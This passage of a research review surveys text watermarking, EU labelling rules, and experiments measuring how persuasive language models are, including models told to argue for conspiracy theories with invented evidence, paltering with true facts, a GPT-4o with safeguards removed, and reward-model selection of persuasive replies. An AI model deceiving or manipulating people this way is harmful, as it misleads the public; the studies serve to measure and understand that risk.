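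3. It keeps the candidate that scores 1. If the scores are equal, it picks one at random.
4. To check a text later, someone with the key works out the scores again and counts the 1s. In ordinary text, about half the tokens score 1. In watermarked text, more do.

Suppose that the model gives "big" a probability of 0.5, "large" 0.3 and "huge" 0.2. The two draws produce different words 62% of the time. The word that the program keeps then scores 1 with a probability of three-quarters, because it scores 0 only if both candidates do. When both draws are the same word, the probability is one-half. Altogether, the chance of a 1 is

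$$0.62 \times 0.75 + 0.38 \times 0.5 = 0.655$$

If every token offered this much choice, a watermarked text of 200 tokens would have about 131 ones instead of 100. Roughly one ordinary text in 100,000 has that many by chance. A watermarked post of 40 tokens would have only about 26 ones instead of 20, and about one ordinary post in 25 has at least that many by chance. The watermark need not make the writing worse, because each token keeps its original probability when averaged over all possible keys. SynthID-Text gets more evidence from each token than this version by holding a knockout tournament among many candidates, with new scores in each round, but short posts are still the hardest to detect.

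A watermark also requires text in which more than one next token is plausible. After "the capital of Peru is", "Lima" is almost the only plausible continuation, so the wording there can't carry the signal. Paraphrasing the text, by hand or with another model, removes much of the watermark.

The largest gap is that watermarking depends on the developer's cooperation. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls how it picks tokens, so they can leave the watermark out. Some companies have also been reluctant to use watermarks. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, OpenAI said it was wary of stigmatising people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native speakers of English.

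### The European labelling rules

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. It requires developers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that software can detect. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake, or to write text that informs the public on matters of public interest, must disclose it. Developers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking output, according to the compliance company Dastra. The European Commission published guidelines on 20 July to go with a code of practice, though Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* points out that the guidelines are not binding.

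The Act's disclosure duty for text has a wide exception. Usercentrics, which sells privacy software, notes that the duty does not apply where a person reviews the text before publication. The exception also requires someone to take editorial responsibility, so a partisan website whose editor reads every draft could publish machine-written articles without a label. A covert operation that already breaks a platform's rules on fake accounts is unlikely to comply with a labelling law, so the rules will mostly affect people who were not trying to deceive anyone.

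### What a label does to the message

AI labels change how people feel about a text. The University of Michigan's *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* (2026) reports that people judged creative writing less authentic and less enjoyable when it was labelled as AI-assisted, even when the words were identical. In Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written*, Zhu and Molnar describe their test of personal messages, such as an apology. Participants who knew that a model had written the message called the sender lazy and insincere.

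Persuasion may be different. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) cites a study whose title states its finding: "Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects". The two sets of results are compatible, because the value of an apology depends largely on whether the sender meant it, while the quality of an argument for a new tax doesn't depend on who wrote it.

Kreps and colleagues tested a much blunter label, a warning above some of their GPT-2 stories about migrants that the article might contain false information, doctored images and AI-generated content. The warning made the stories less credible to readers, particularly Democrats. Opinions about building a border wall followed party lines with or without the warning, but the stories had barely changed opinions, so there was little effect for a warning to reverse.

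A label that only honest publishers use could also make unlabelled text look more trustworthy, if readers come to assume that a person wrote it. Many seem to assume this already. In Zhu and Molnar's study, participants who were told nothing about who wrote a message judged the sender just as favourably as those who were told a person wrote it.

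## Whether larger models are more persuasive

The argument's third premise is that false content persuades some of its readers. Text can pass as human without persuading anyone, and the GPT-2 stories about migrants that Kreps and colleagues tested barely changed readers' opinions. Most experiments on persuasion by language models use political arguments, which may be true, false or debatable, and only a few have a model deliberately promote a false belief. These experiments still show how far a model's writing can shift opinions and whether a larger model shifts them further.

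### Measuring a change of mind

Researchers could simply ask people whether a message persuaded them, but people may not know, or may give the answer they think the researchers want. Instead, researchers decide at random who reads the message and who doesn't, then ask both groups the same question. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in age, party and everything else, so a difference larger than chance must come from the message. The persuasive effect is that difference:

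$$\text{effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{message}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

If 38% of readers support sanctions and 30% of the control group do, the effect is 8 percentage points. This is a net figure, since the message may have turned some readers against sanctions.

$Y$ can be the share of people who agree with a statement or their average position on a scale from 0 to 100, and the choice can greatly change the size of the measured effect. Suppose a message moves everyone up the scale by 5 points, and 12% of people started just below the midpoint, above which they count as agreeing. The average rises by 5 points, but the share who agree rises by 12 percentage points. An effect of 20 points in one experiment may therefore reflect no more persuasion than an effect of 10 points in another that measures $Y$ differently.

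Comparing models also requires a large number of participants. With 1,000 people in each group and about 30% of them agreeing, chance alone can shift the difference between groups by about 4 percentage points either way, so two models whose true effects are 6 and 8 points would be hard to tell apart.

### GPT-3 against real propaganda

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared articles written by GPT-3 with six short propaganda articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Russia or Iran. For each topic, the prompt contained one or two sentences from the original article that made its main point, plus three propaganda articles on unrelated subjects. Brown and colleagues used the same kind of few-shot prompting for news, but here the examples were propaganda. GPT-3 wrote three articles per topic, and the researchers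 discarded outputs only for being too long or too short.

They also summed up each original in one sentence, such as "Western sanctions have led to a shortage of medical supplies in Syria". Several of these claims were false or debatable. In December 2021, 8,221 American adults rated their agreement with the claims on four topics without reading anything about them, then read articles on the other two topics and rated their agreement with those claims.

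| What people had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% | |
| GPT-3's articles, all 18 | 43.5% | 19.1 |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% | 21.2 |
| GPT-3's articles from a better-written prompt | 46.4% | 22.0 |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% | 23.0 |
| Better-written prompt, best of three articles | 52.7% | 28.3 |

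With almost no human effort, GPT-3 achieved about five-sixths of the effect of the original propaganda. After someone removed the two articles that failed to make the claim, the remaining gap was small enough to be chance. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-3's effect as 21.2 points, the figure after this removal.) The last row overstates the model's performance because the researchers used the survey answers themselves to identify the best article on each topic. Lucky results therefore count in GPT-3's favour, whereas a propagandist would have to guess which article will work. The original propaganda also had only one article per topic.

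These effects are far larger than any Kreps and colleagues found for GPT-2, probably in part because the topics differed. Few Americans have a settled view on medical supplies in Syria, so someone who has just read an article about them has little else to go on, while views on immigration policy are older and firmer. The original propaganda was also a modest standard of comparison, since only 38.7% of readers found it trustworthy. The result still supports the premises about both prompts and persuasion, because a general-purpose model that nobody had trained for propaganda came close to matching professional propagandists.

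### One message from each of 24 models

GPT-3 is a single model, so its success doesn't show whether size matters. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 24 models in spring 2024 for *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025). Twenty-two were open-weight base models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. The researchers fine-tuned these on the same 10,000 examples of instructions and responses, so that differences in post-training would not hide the effect of size. The other two were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the strongest models available. Their sizes are secret, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each.

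Each model wrote three messages of around 200 words on each of ten American policy questions, such as whether to abolish the electoral college. That made 720 messages. The 25,982 participants read one message by a model, one by a human researcher, or nothing, and then gave their opinion on a scale. For a model of average size, the effect was 5.77 points. It rose with the natural logarithm of the number of parameters $N$:

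$$\Delta\,\text{effect} \approx 1.26 \times \ln\frac{N_2}{N_1}$$

Doubling a model's size adds about 0.9 points, and a tenfold increase adds $1.26 \times \ln 10 \approx 2.9$. Going from 7 to 70 billion parameters therefore adds as much as going from 70 to 700 billion, though the second increase costs far more. In direct comparisons, neither GPT-4 Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was reliably more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a Chinese open-weight model small enough to run on a good laptop. None of the models was reliably more persuasive than the human messages, which came from an earlier experiment that found them effective.

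The preprint *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* reported only a logarithmic curve, which never levels off. The published paper also tried several other curves, and the best fit was an S-shaped one that approaches a ceiling. The S-curve predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and that a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 points more persuasive. The logarithmic curve predicts gains of 2.9 and 5.8 points. The data do not separate the two curves very well. The S-curve fits clearly better by one standard measure, but the two are nearly level by another, and their average errors in predicting a model left out of the calculation were 1.40 and 1.47. The experiment is good evidence that gains from size are small for a single message, but weaker evidence that they are about to stop.

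### Staying on topic

Hackenburg and colleagues found that a model's persuasive effect was predicted by a basic measure they call task completion. A message earned one point for mostly correct spelling and grammar, one for being about the assigned issue, and one for arguing on the assigned side. They also measured length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and moral and emotional language. Differences in features like length or emotion might have explained why larger models would persuade better, but none of these features reliably predicted a model's effect.

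Models that averaged 2 points or less on task completion were not persuasive on average, while persuasiveness rose steeply among those scoring between 2.5 and 3. After the researchers adjusted for task completion, model size no longer made a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus already had perfect scores, so if size helps by improving task completion, even larger models would not become more persuasive in this way.

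The researchers advise treating this explanation as tentative. They did not assign task completion at random, and larger models may also have improved in ways nobody measured. With 24 models, it is hard to separate the effects of two qualities that increase together.

The pattern still fits earlier experiments on emergent abilities, which found that a model has to be able to do a task at all before anyone can see it improve. The smallest models in the study often wrote incoherent text or went off topic, and over that range persuasiveness increased a lot with size. Once a model could reliably write 200 sensible words on the assigned side of a question, further gains were slight. The increase looks gradual because the study included 22 models below 72 billion parameters. With three or four widely spaced models, it might well have looked like a sudden jump followed by a plateau.

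Schaeffer and colleagues wondered whether readers have a threshold of their own, below which a slightly better text makes no difference. The steep rise between 2.5 and 3 could be a sign of one. It could also occur because a model that argues for the wrong side in half its messages moves readers in both directions, so its average effect is near zero.

A propagandist who posts short messages would gain little by paying for the most powerful model, because a small open-weight model writes messages that are nearly as persuasive. For the same reason, a safeguard that covers only the largest models would do little to prevent this kind of propaganda.

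### Talking instead of reading

A 200-word message may be too short to reveal a better model's advantage. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested conversations instead. In three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them. Participants rated their views from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could stop after two turns without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes.

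Some participants only read a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.60 points (52%) for GPT-4.5, raising the effect from roughly 7 points to 10. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message, but its studies were smaller and could easily have missed a three-point difference.

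Larger models were also more persuasive in conversation. Each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.59 points (margin of error 1.07 to 2.13). Among open-weight models fine-tuned identically for conversation, the gain was 1.83 points. A straight line against the logarithm of compute fit the results as well as a flexible curve did, so there was no sign of the ceiling that the study of single messages suggested. Conversation is harder for a model than writing a short essay because it has to answer objections it could not foresee, which may leave more room for improvement.

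The slope is not directly comparable to the 2.9 points for single messages, because that figure is for a tenfold increase in parameters, not compute. The earlier study also included much smaller models, where most of the improvement occurred.

Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o had a persuasive effect of 11.76 points, compared with 10.51 for GPT-4.5 and 9.05 for Grok-3, which are probably much larger. In a direct comparison, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version. Both presumably have the same number of parameters, so most of the difference must come from post-training. By the slope above, a developer would need more than a hundred times the compute to get the same gain from scale.

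### Training a model to persuade

OpenAI did not set out to make GPT-4o better at arguing about British politics, as far as anyone knows. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried doing so deliberately, in two ways. They fine-tuned models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment, which had almost no effect on persuasion (0.26 points). The second method worked much better:

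1. Train a separate "reward model" on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply will change the other person's opinion.
2. At each turn, have the chatbot write at least 12 possible replies.
3. Send the reply that the reward model scores highest.

Choosing among candidate replies at each turn added 2.32 points on average to two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 405 billion parameters. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or exceeding that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Models that companies had already post-trained gained only 0.63 points, possibly because their candidate replies were too alike for the choice to matter.

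The researchers conclude that people with limited computing power could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on the largest models. However, the 8-billion-parameter model relied on a reward model to pick its replies, and that reward model was a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. Someone copying the method would need substitutes for both GPT-4o and the conversations. A government could manage that more easily than an individual, although better open-weight models and published conversations make the method easier to copy.

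*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on conspiracy websites, which stopped it refusing requests, and then on persuasive arguments. Training on the arguments increased the model's persuasive effect by 0.30 standard deviations. Further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added almost nothing. With 835 participants in five groups, the study was too small to settle much, and its GPT-4 texts did no better than neutral ones, which conflicts with the far larger study of single messages. The results still suggest that fine-tuning can work, although it failed in the British experiments.

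### Facts, stories and personal details

Each model in the British experiments also received one of eight instructions about how to argue. They included telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, listening at length before arguing, and presenting as many facts and as much evidence as possible. The instruction to use facts had the largest effect, 10.60 points, which was 27% more than the 8.34 points for "be as persuasive as you can". Moral appeals and long listening did worse than that plain instruction, although researchers who study human persuasion regard both well.

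Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in the conversations. Each additional claim was associated with an increase in persuasion of about 0.30 points. Across all combinations of model, training and instruction, the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between conditions. The ability to produce many claims quickly may be one advantage a model has over a human campaigner, who cannot recall two dozen relevant figures in ten minutes.

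Tailoring arguments to the individual had a much smaller effect. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in some versions also age, education, party and other details. This added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one. Hackenburg and Margetts had already found that messages GPT-4 tailored to the reader were no more persuasive than its generic ones (*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, 2024), and Argyle's group reached a similar result.

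*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi and colleagues, provides the main evidence on the other side. In the study, 900 people debated either GPT-4 or a human. Dalmiere and colleagues summarise its result as an 81.2% increase in the odds of persuasion when GPT-4 had personal information, which would raise a 50% chance of persuasion to about 64%. The comparison was with a human opponent who had no such information, so the figure combines the benefit of personal details with any advantage GPT-4 already had. An older set of four studies, with 1,788 participants, did find that personalised ChatGPT messages were more persuasive than generic ones on subjects such as exercise and charitable giving. Personal details may help more on such subjects than in politics, where the large experiments point to a small benefit.

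One good argument sent to everybody seems to work nearly as well as arguments tailored to each person. This somewhat weakens the common fear that propagandists will use models to write a different lie for every voter.

### More claims, and more of them false

A model that produces facts in bulk may get many of them wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations and had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate each one's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers (correlation of 0.84). The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

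Models were less accurate under the settings that made them most persuasive. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o was also about 13 points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by about 2 points.

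The researchers also used the results to find the 500 conversations whose combination of model, training and instructions should have been the most persuasive:

| | Average condition | Most persuasive conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Effect on people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
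| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and between six and seven in the most persuasive ones. Nobody had told these models to lie, so even a campaign that only wanted to win an argument would have spread a good deal of misinformation.

The inaccurate claims were not necessarily what persuaded people. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive. Instructing the 405-billion-parameter Llama to make information up did not make it more persuasive either, but this test was weak. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points, too little to show whether they persuade better or worse than accurate ones. The most likely explanation is that a model pushed to supply more and more evidence runs out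 of good evidence and starts adding inaccurate claims.

Among the identically fine-tuned models, larger ones made fewer false claims. This did not hold for the companies' own models, where GPT-4.5 made more false claims than GPT-3.5, which is more than two years older.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

Opinions about a candidate ought to be harder to change than opinions about housing policy, because most voters have already chosen. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had models argue for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations shifted people's preferences more than video advertisements usually do. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), which covers this study and the British one, reports that opposition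 voters shifted by 10 points or more in many cases. Lin's group also tested persuasion on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelics, and *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) reports that sceptics moved by nearly 15 points.

Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that these chatbots were equally persuasive whether or not they told the truth. This agrees with the British finding that inaccuracy neither helped nor hurt. Two political scientists quoted by Nature Asia (2025) point out that the models also made false claims when explicitly instructed to stay truthful.

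Lin's comparison with advertising relied on the results of older experiments, with different participants and questions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, put a real advertisement and the chatbots into the same experiment. In August 2025, 12,988 Americans saw an unrelated video, watched a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds, or talked with one of four models. The advertisement argued for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. A second topic was opposition to a $15 minimum wage. The effects below refer to the share of people who took the side being argued:

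| | College fees (points) | Minimum wage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.4 | 15.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20.9 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.0 | 11.7 |
| Grok 4 | 18.8 | 12.7 |
| All four models | 20.3 | 13.6 |
| Campaign advertisement | 13.5 | 5.9 |

All four models were more persuasive than the advertisement on both topics. The figure of 5.9 for the minimum-wage advertisement is less certain than the rest. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of that advertisement, so the researchers took the effect from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants.

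Comparing a chatbot with an advertisement tests the format as much as the persuader. In a typical conversation, the chatbot wrote over 600 words and answered objections, while a one-minute advertisement has time for perhaps 150 words and cannot answer anything. To learn whether a model argues better than a person, researchers have to give the person the same opportunity. OpenAI did this for its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) and found that voice conversations with GPT-4o had 65% of the effect of conversations with a human. GPT-4o's articles and text chats were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, although they did better in three of twelve comparisons. GPT-4o is now old, and a current model might well be more persuasive than a person. However, a campaign cannot hire a person to talk to every voter, so an advertisement may be the more realistic alternative to a chatbot.

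Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in November 2025 with 6,157 people, in which each model argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again came first, with an average effect of 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). An older Claude model had done no better than advertisements in their previous work, and partly for this reason they conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their two experiments can't confirm this, because the participants and the arguments changed along with the models. The stable difference between companies suggests that training matters at least as much as general ability.

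Chen's group also repeated the test of instructions, using the request for facts that had worked best in Britain. Compared with a plain instruction to persuade, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's, which had been the largest of any model, from 20.4 to 11.0. GPT-5 also urged people to take action, such as calling their representative, unusually often. Conversations with more of this urging showed larger changes of opinion, but the group warns that the opinion change may come first, since a model may start suggesting action once the person is beginning to agree.

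### From opinions to signatures

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested whether models can get people to act, rather than just move a few points on a scale. They had models such as GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro talk with 14,779 British adults about one of eight real petitions, on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, people had to visit another website and leave their name and email address. Talking about the petition raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other, compared with talking about a non-political topic. It made little difference which model people talked to.

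The instruction to give facts about the issue was among the best at changing opinions but the worst of eight at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. An instruction that let the model combine all the techniques raised it by 23.7. Across the different models and instructions, the effect on opinion did not predict the effect on signing. One experiment had only 15 combinations and the other had eight, so they could have missed a moderate link. But opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had.

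If that holds more widely, the scaling results for opinions may not apply to behaviour. For example, a false rumour can send a party's existing supporters to a protest without changing their opinions.

### Paid to pay attention

Nearly all of these participants were paid to read or talk, and many knew that a model would try to persuade them, which may have made some wary and others more willing to agree. People are also less persuaded by a chatbot they distrust, as *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found when participants believed that ChatGPT was politically slanted. Presumably a campaign's own chatbot would face the same suspicion, but a covert one would not.

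Evidence about how long the effects last is limited and inconsistent. In the British experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. OpenAI surveyed its participants again after only one week and found an effect of 0.8% for voice conversations. The studies of single messages and real propaganda measured opinions only straight after reading. An effect that fades within a week could still decide a vote if the message arrives the day before, but a campaign that wants to change beliefs for longer would have to repeat its messages.

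The bigger problem in estimating real-world harm is that participants paid more attention than people normally would. Someone scrolling through a phone may never finish a 200-word post, let alone argue with a chatbot for nine minutes, as the researchers who ran the largest experiments acknowledge. The comparison between large and small models is more reliable than the size of the effects, because the experiments held participants' attention equally for every model. Inattention would probably shrink the effect of a good message from a 7-billion-parameter model and one from GPT-4 by about the same proportion.

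## Whether models persuade people of falsehoods as well as of truths

In the British experiments on political persuasion, inaccurate claims made a model neither more nor less persuasive. But those models argued about policy questions on which neither side is simply true. To learn how well models spread misinformation, researchers have to have a model argue for a false conclusion and see whether people come to believe it.

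One prediction is that models persuade people more easily of truths than of falsehoods. More and better evidence exists for true claims, and people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones, so it should be easier for a model to convince people that the moon landings happened than that NASA faked them. The opposing prediction is that falsehoods persuade just as well, because listeners cannot check claims in the middle of a conversation and will believe anything that looks like a fact. A liar might even be more persuasive, because they can invent exactly the evidence they need.

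Both predictions assume that people are persuaded mainly by facts, and there is good evidence for this. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a chatbot that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as one told to persuade. The effect was much smaller when the chatbot was forbidden to use evidence. But these chatbots were arguing against conspiracy theories, so the experiment doesn't show whether invented facts would have worked as well.

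### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, in which 3,996 American adults each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, because committed believers and committed sceptics differ in too many other ways to compare fairly. They then randomly assigned a model to argue for or against the theory in a conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for one nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

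The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version with its safeguards removed. The second used the standard version, which still argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In both, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, the researchers told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it | False claims when arguing against it |
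|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model could lie, truth had no advantage on average. But in the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The model made many people slightly more suspicious and talked a smaller number out of their theory almost completely.

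Instructing the model to be accurate did not weaken its debunking, but cut the rise in belief by about three-fifths compared with the standard model. In 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory even though it had been told to, and often ended up arguing against it as it laid out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but raised belief only 64% as much as the standard model did.

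Costello and colleagues attribute the reduction largely to the conversations in which the model did not comply, but their figures suggest a more even split between those conversations and weaker arguments. Since 64% of 11.9 is 7.6, weaker arguments alone would account for about 4.3 of the 7.3 points lost, leaving about 3 for the conversations that went the other way.

The third experiment is also less certain than the other two. The first version of *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* described all three as preregistered, meaning the researchers had filed their plans in advance. The latest version says they filed no separate plan for the third and treats its results as exploratory.

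These results apply to people who were initially unsure and gave a chatbot their full attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that eight weeks with a chatbot that covertly argued against people's views on basic income had about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation.

### Misleading with true statements

GPT-4o could evidently make a false theory more believable without making many false statements. Even when it had permission to lie, about three-quarters of its claims in support of conspiracy theories were not rated false. Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims and found that belief in the theory still rose by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. The experiments did not assign accuracy at random, so these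 conversations may have been about the theories with the most suggestive facts behind them.

The researchers call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. Suppose that 50,000 elderly people receive a new vaccine and 150 of them die within a month. A post that reports both numbers is accurate, but it misleads if it leaves out that about 150 people in a group of that size and age would die in a typical month without the vaccine. A fact-checker checking each claim in the post will find nothing to correct, and a model told to be accurate can still select which accurate claims to include.

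In *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026) sorted 3,360 deceptive messages from four families of models into eight strategies and tested them on 602 people. Manipulating information and exploiting uncertainty worked particularly well, especially on people who knew little about the topic. Ten other participants, who thought aloud as they read such messages, often accepted the overall story even when they distrusted particular details. Some readers of GPT-2's news stories had similarly noticed errors and explained them away.

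### Four newer models

For their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues gave 1,272 people one of four newer models, all with their usual safeguards. The prompt again allowed the models to invent evidence. When told to argue for the conspiracy theory, they behaved very differently:

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | Share of its claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
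|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused outright in 15.6%, so people assigned to hear a case for their theory ended up believing it less. The other three models readily promoted the theories. When told to argue against them, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3, so neither true nor false claims were consistently more persuasive.

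Models that made false claims more often were not more persuasive. Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude's, but Claude raised belief at least as much. All three newer models raised belief more than GPT-4o had, though greater ability may not be the reason. They wrote about twice as much per conversation as standard GPT-4o, and the participants who talked with them were on average more than ten years younger than those in the first two experiments.

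### Corrections and social media posts

After each conversation that promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told the participant that the model might have used false information. A second model, which had the full transcript, then rebutted the false claims one by one. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points and left it 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, belief ended 3.2 points below its starting level.

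The beliefs were therefore easy to reverse, but the researchers tested correction under ideal conditions. The correction came within minutes, addressed exactly the claims the person had heard, and came with an admission of deception. People misled by a covert campaign rarely get any of these advantages.

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. When the models promoted the theory, the share who would post in support changed much less, rising by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, and each of these increases could be due to chance.

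Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they say in public, since sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, a model can convince people of a conspiracy theory without leading many of them to promote it, which would slow its spread. This caution would not help much in an election, because people can vote based on a false belief without posting about it. The posts in the study were also imaginary, so nobody's reputation was at stake.

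### Quiz answers and news headlines

Persuasion towards truth and towards falsehood is easier to compare in a quiz, where every question has a known right answer. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people answered ten two-option questions covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, who tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. Quiz-takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz-taker chose the answer they were promoting.

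| Quiz-takers' situation | Right answers | Difference from working alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 |
| A person argued for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 |
| A person argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid humans, both when arguing for right answers and when arguing for wrong ones. It lowered accuracy by 15.1 percentage points when arguing for wrong answers and raised it by 12.2 when arguing for right ones, so by this measure falsehood had a slight advantage. But people working alone got only about 30% of answers wrong, which left far fewer mistakes to correct than right answers to spoil. Claude's net effect was to correct about 41% of the mistakes ($12.2/29.8$) and spoil about 22% of the right answers ($15.1/70.2$).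 By that measure, truth had a clear advantage, presumably because many people knew the right answer and were hard to talk out of it.

Claude's success at promoting wrong answers also fell as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while its success with right answers did not clearly change. Quiz-takers who stayed confident in a right answer despite Claude's arguments were less willing to follow its advice afterwards. Liu and colleagues found a similar decline with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, but none with human persuaders. DeepSeek was also better than people at promoting wrong answers, although the comparison used the human persuaders from the first experiment.

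Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, tested a different format, an AI system that appeared to check facts. They used a few-shot prompt with 12 example explanations to make GPT-3 explain why a true headline was false or a false one true. They also produced honest explanations for the same headlines. The 589 participants rated headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the system's verdict with or without an explanation, and could then revise their ratings.

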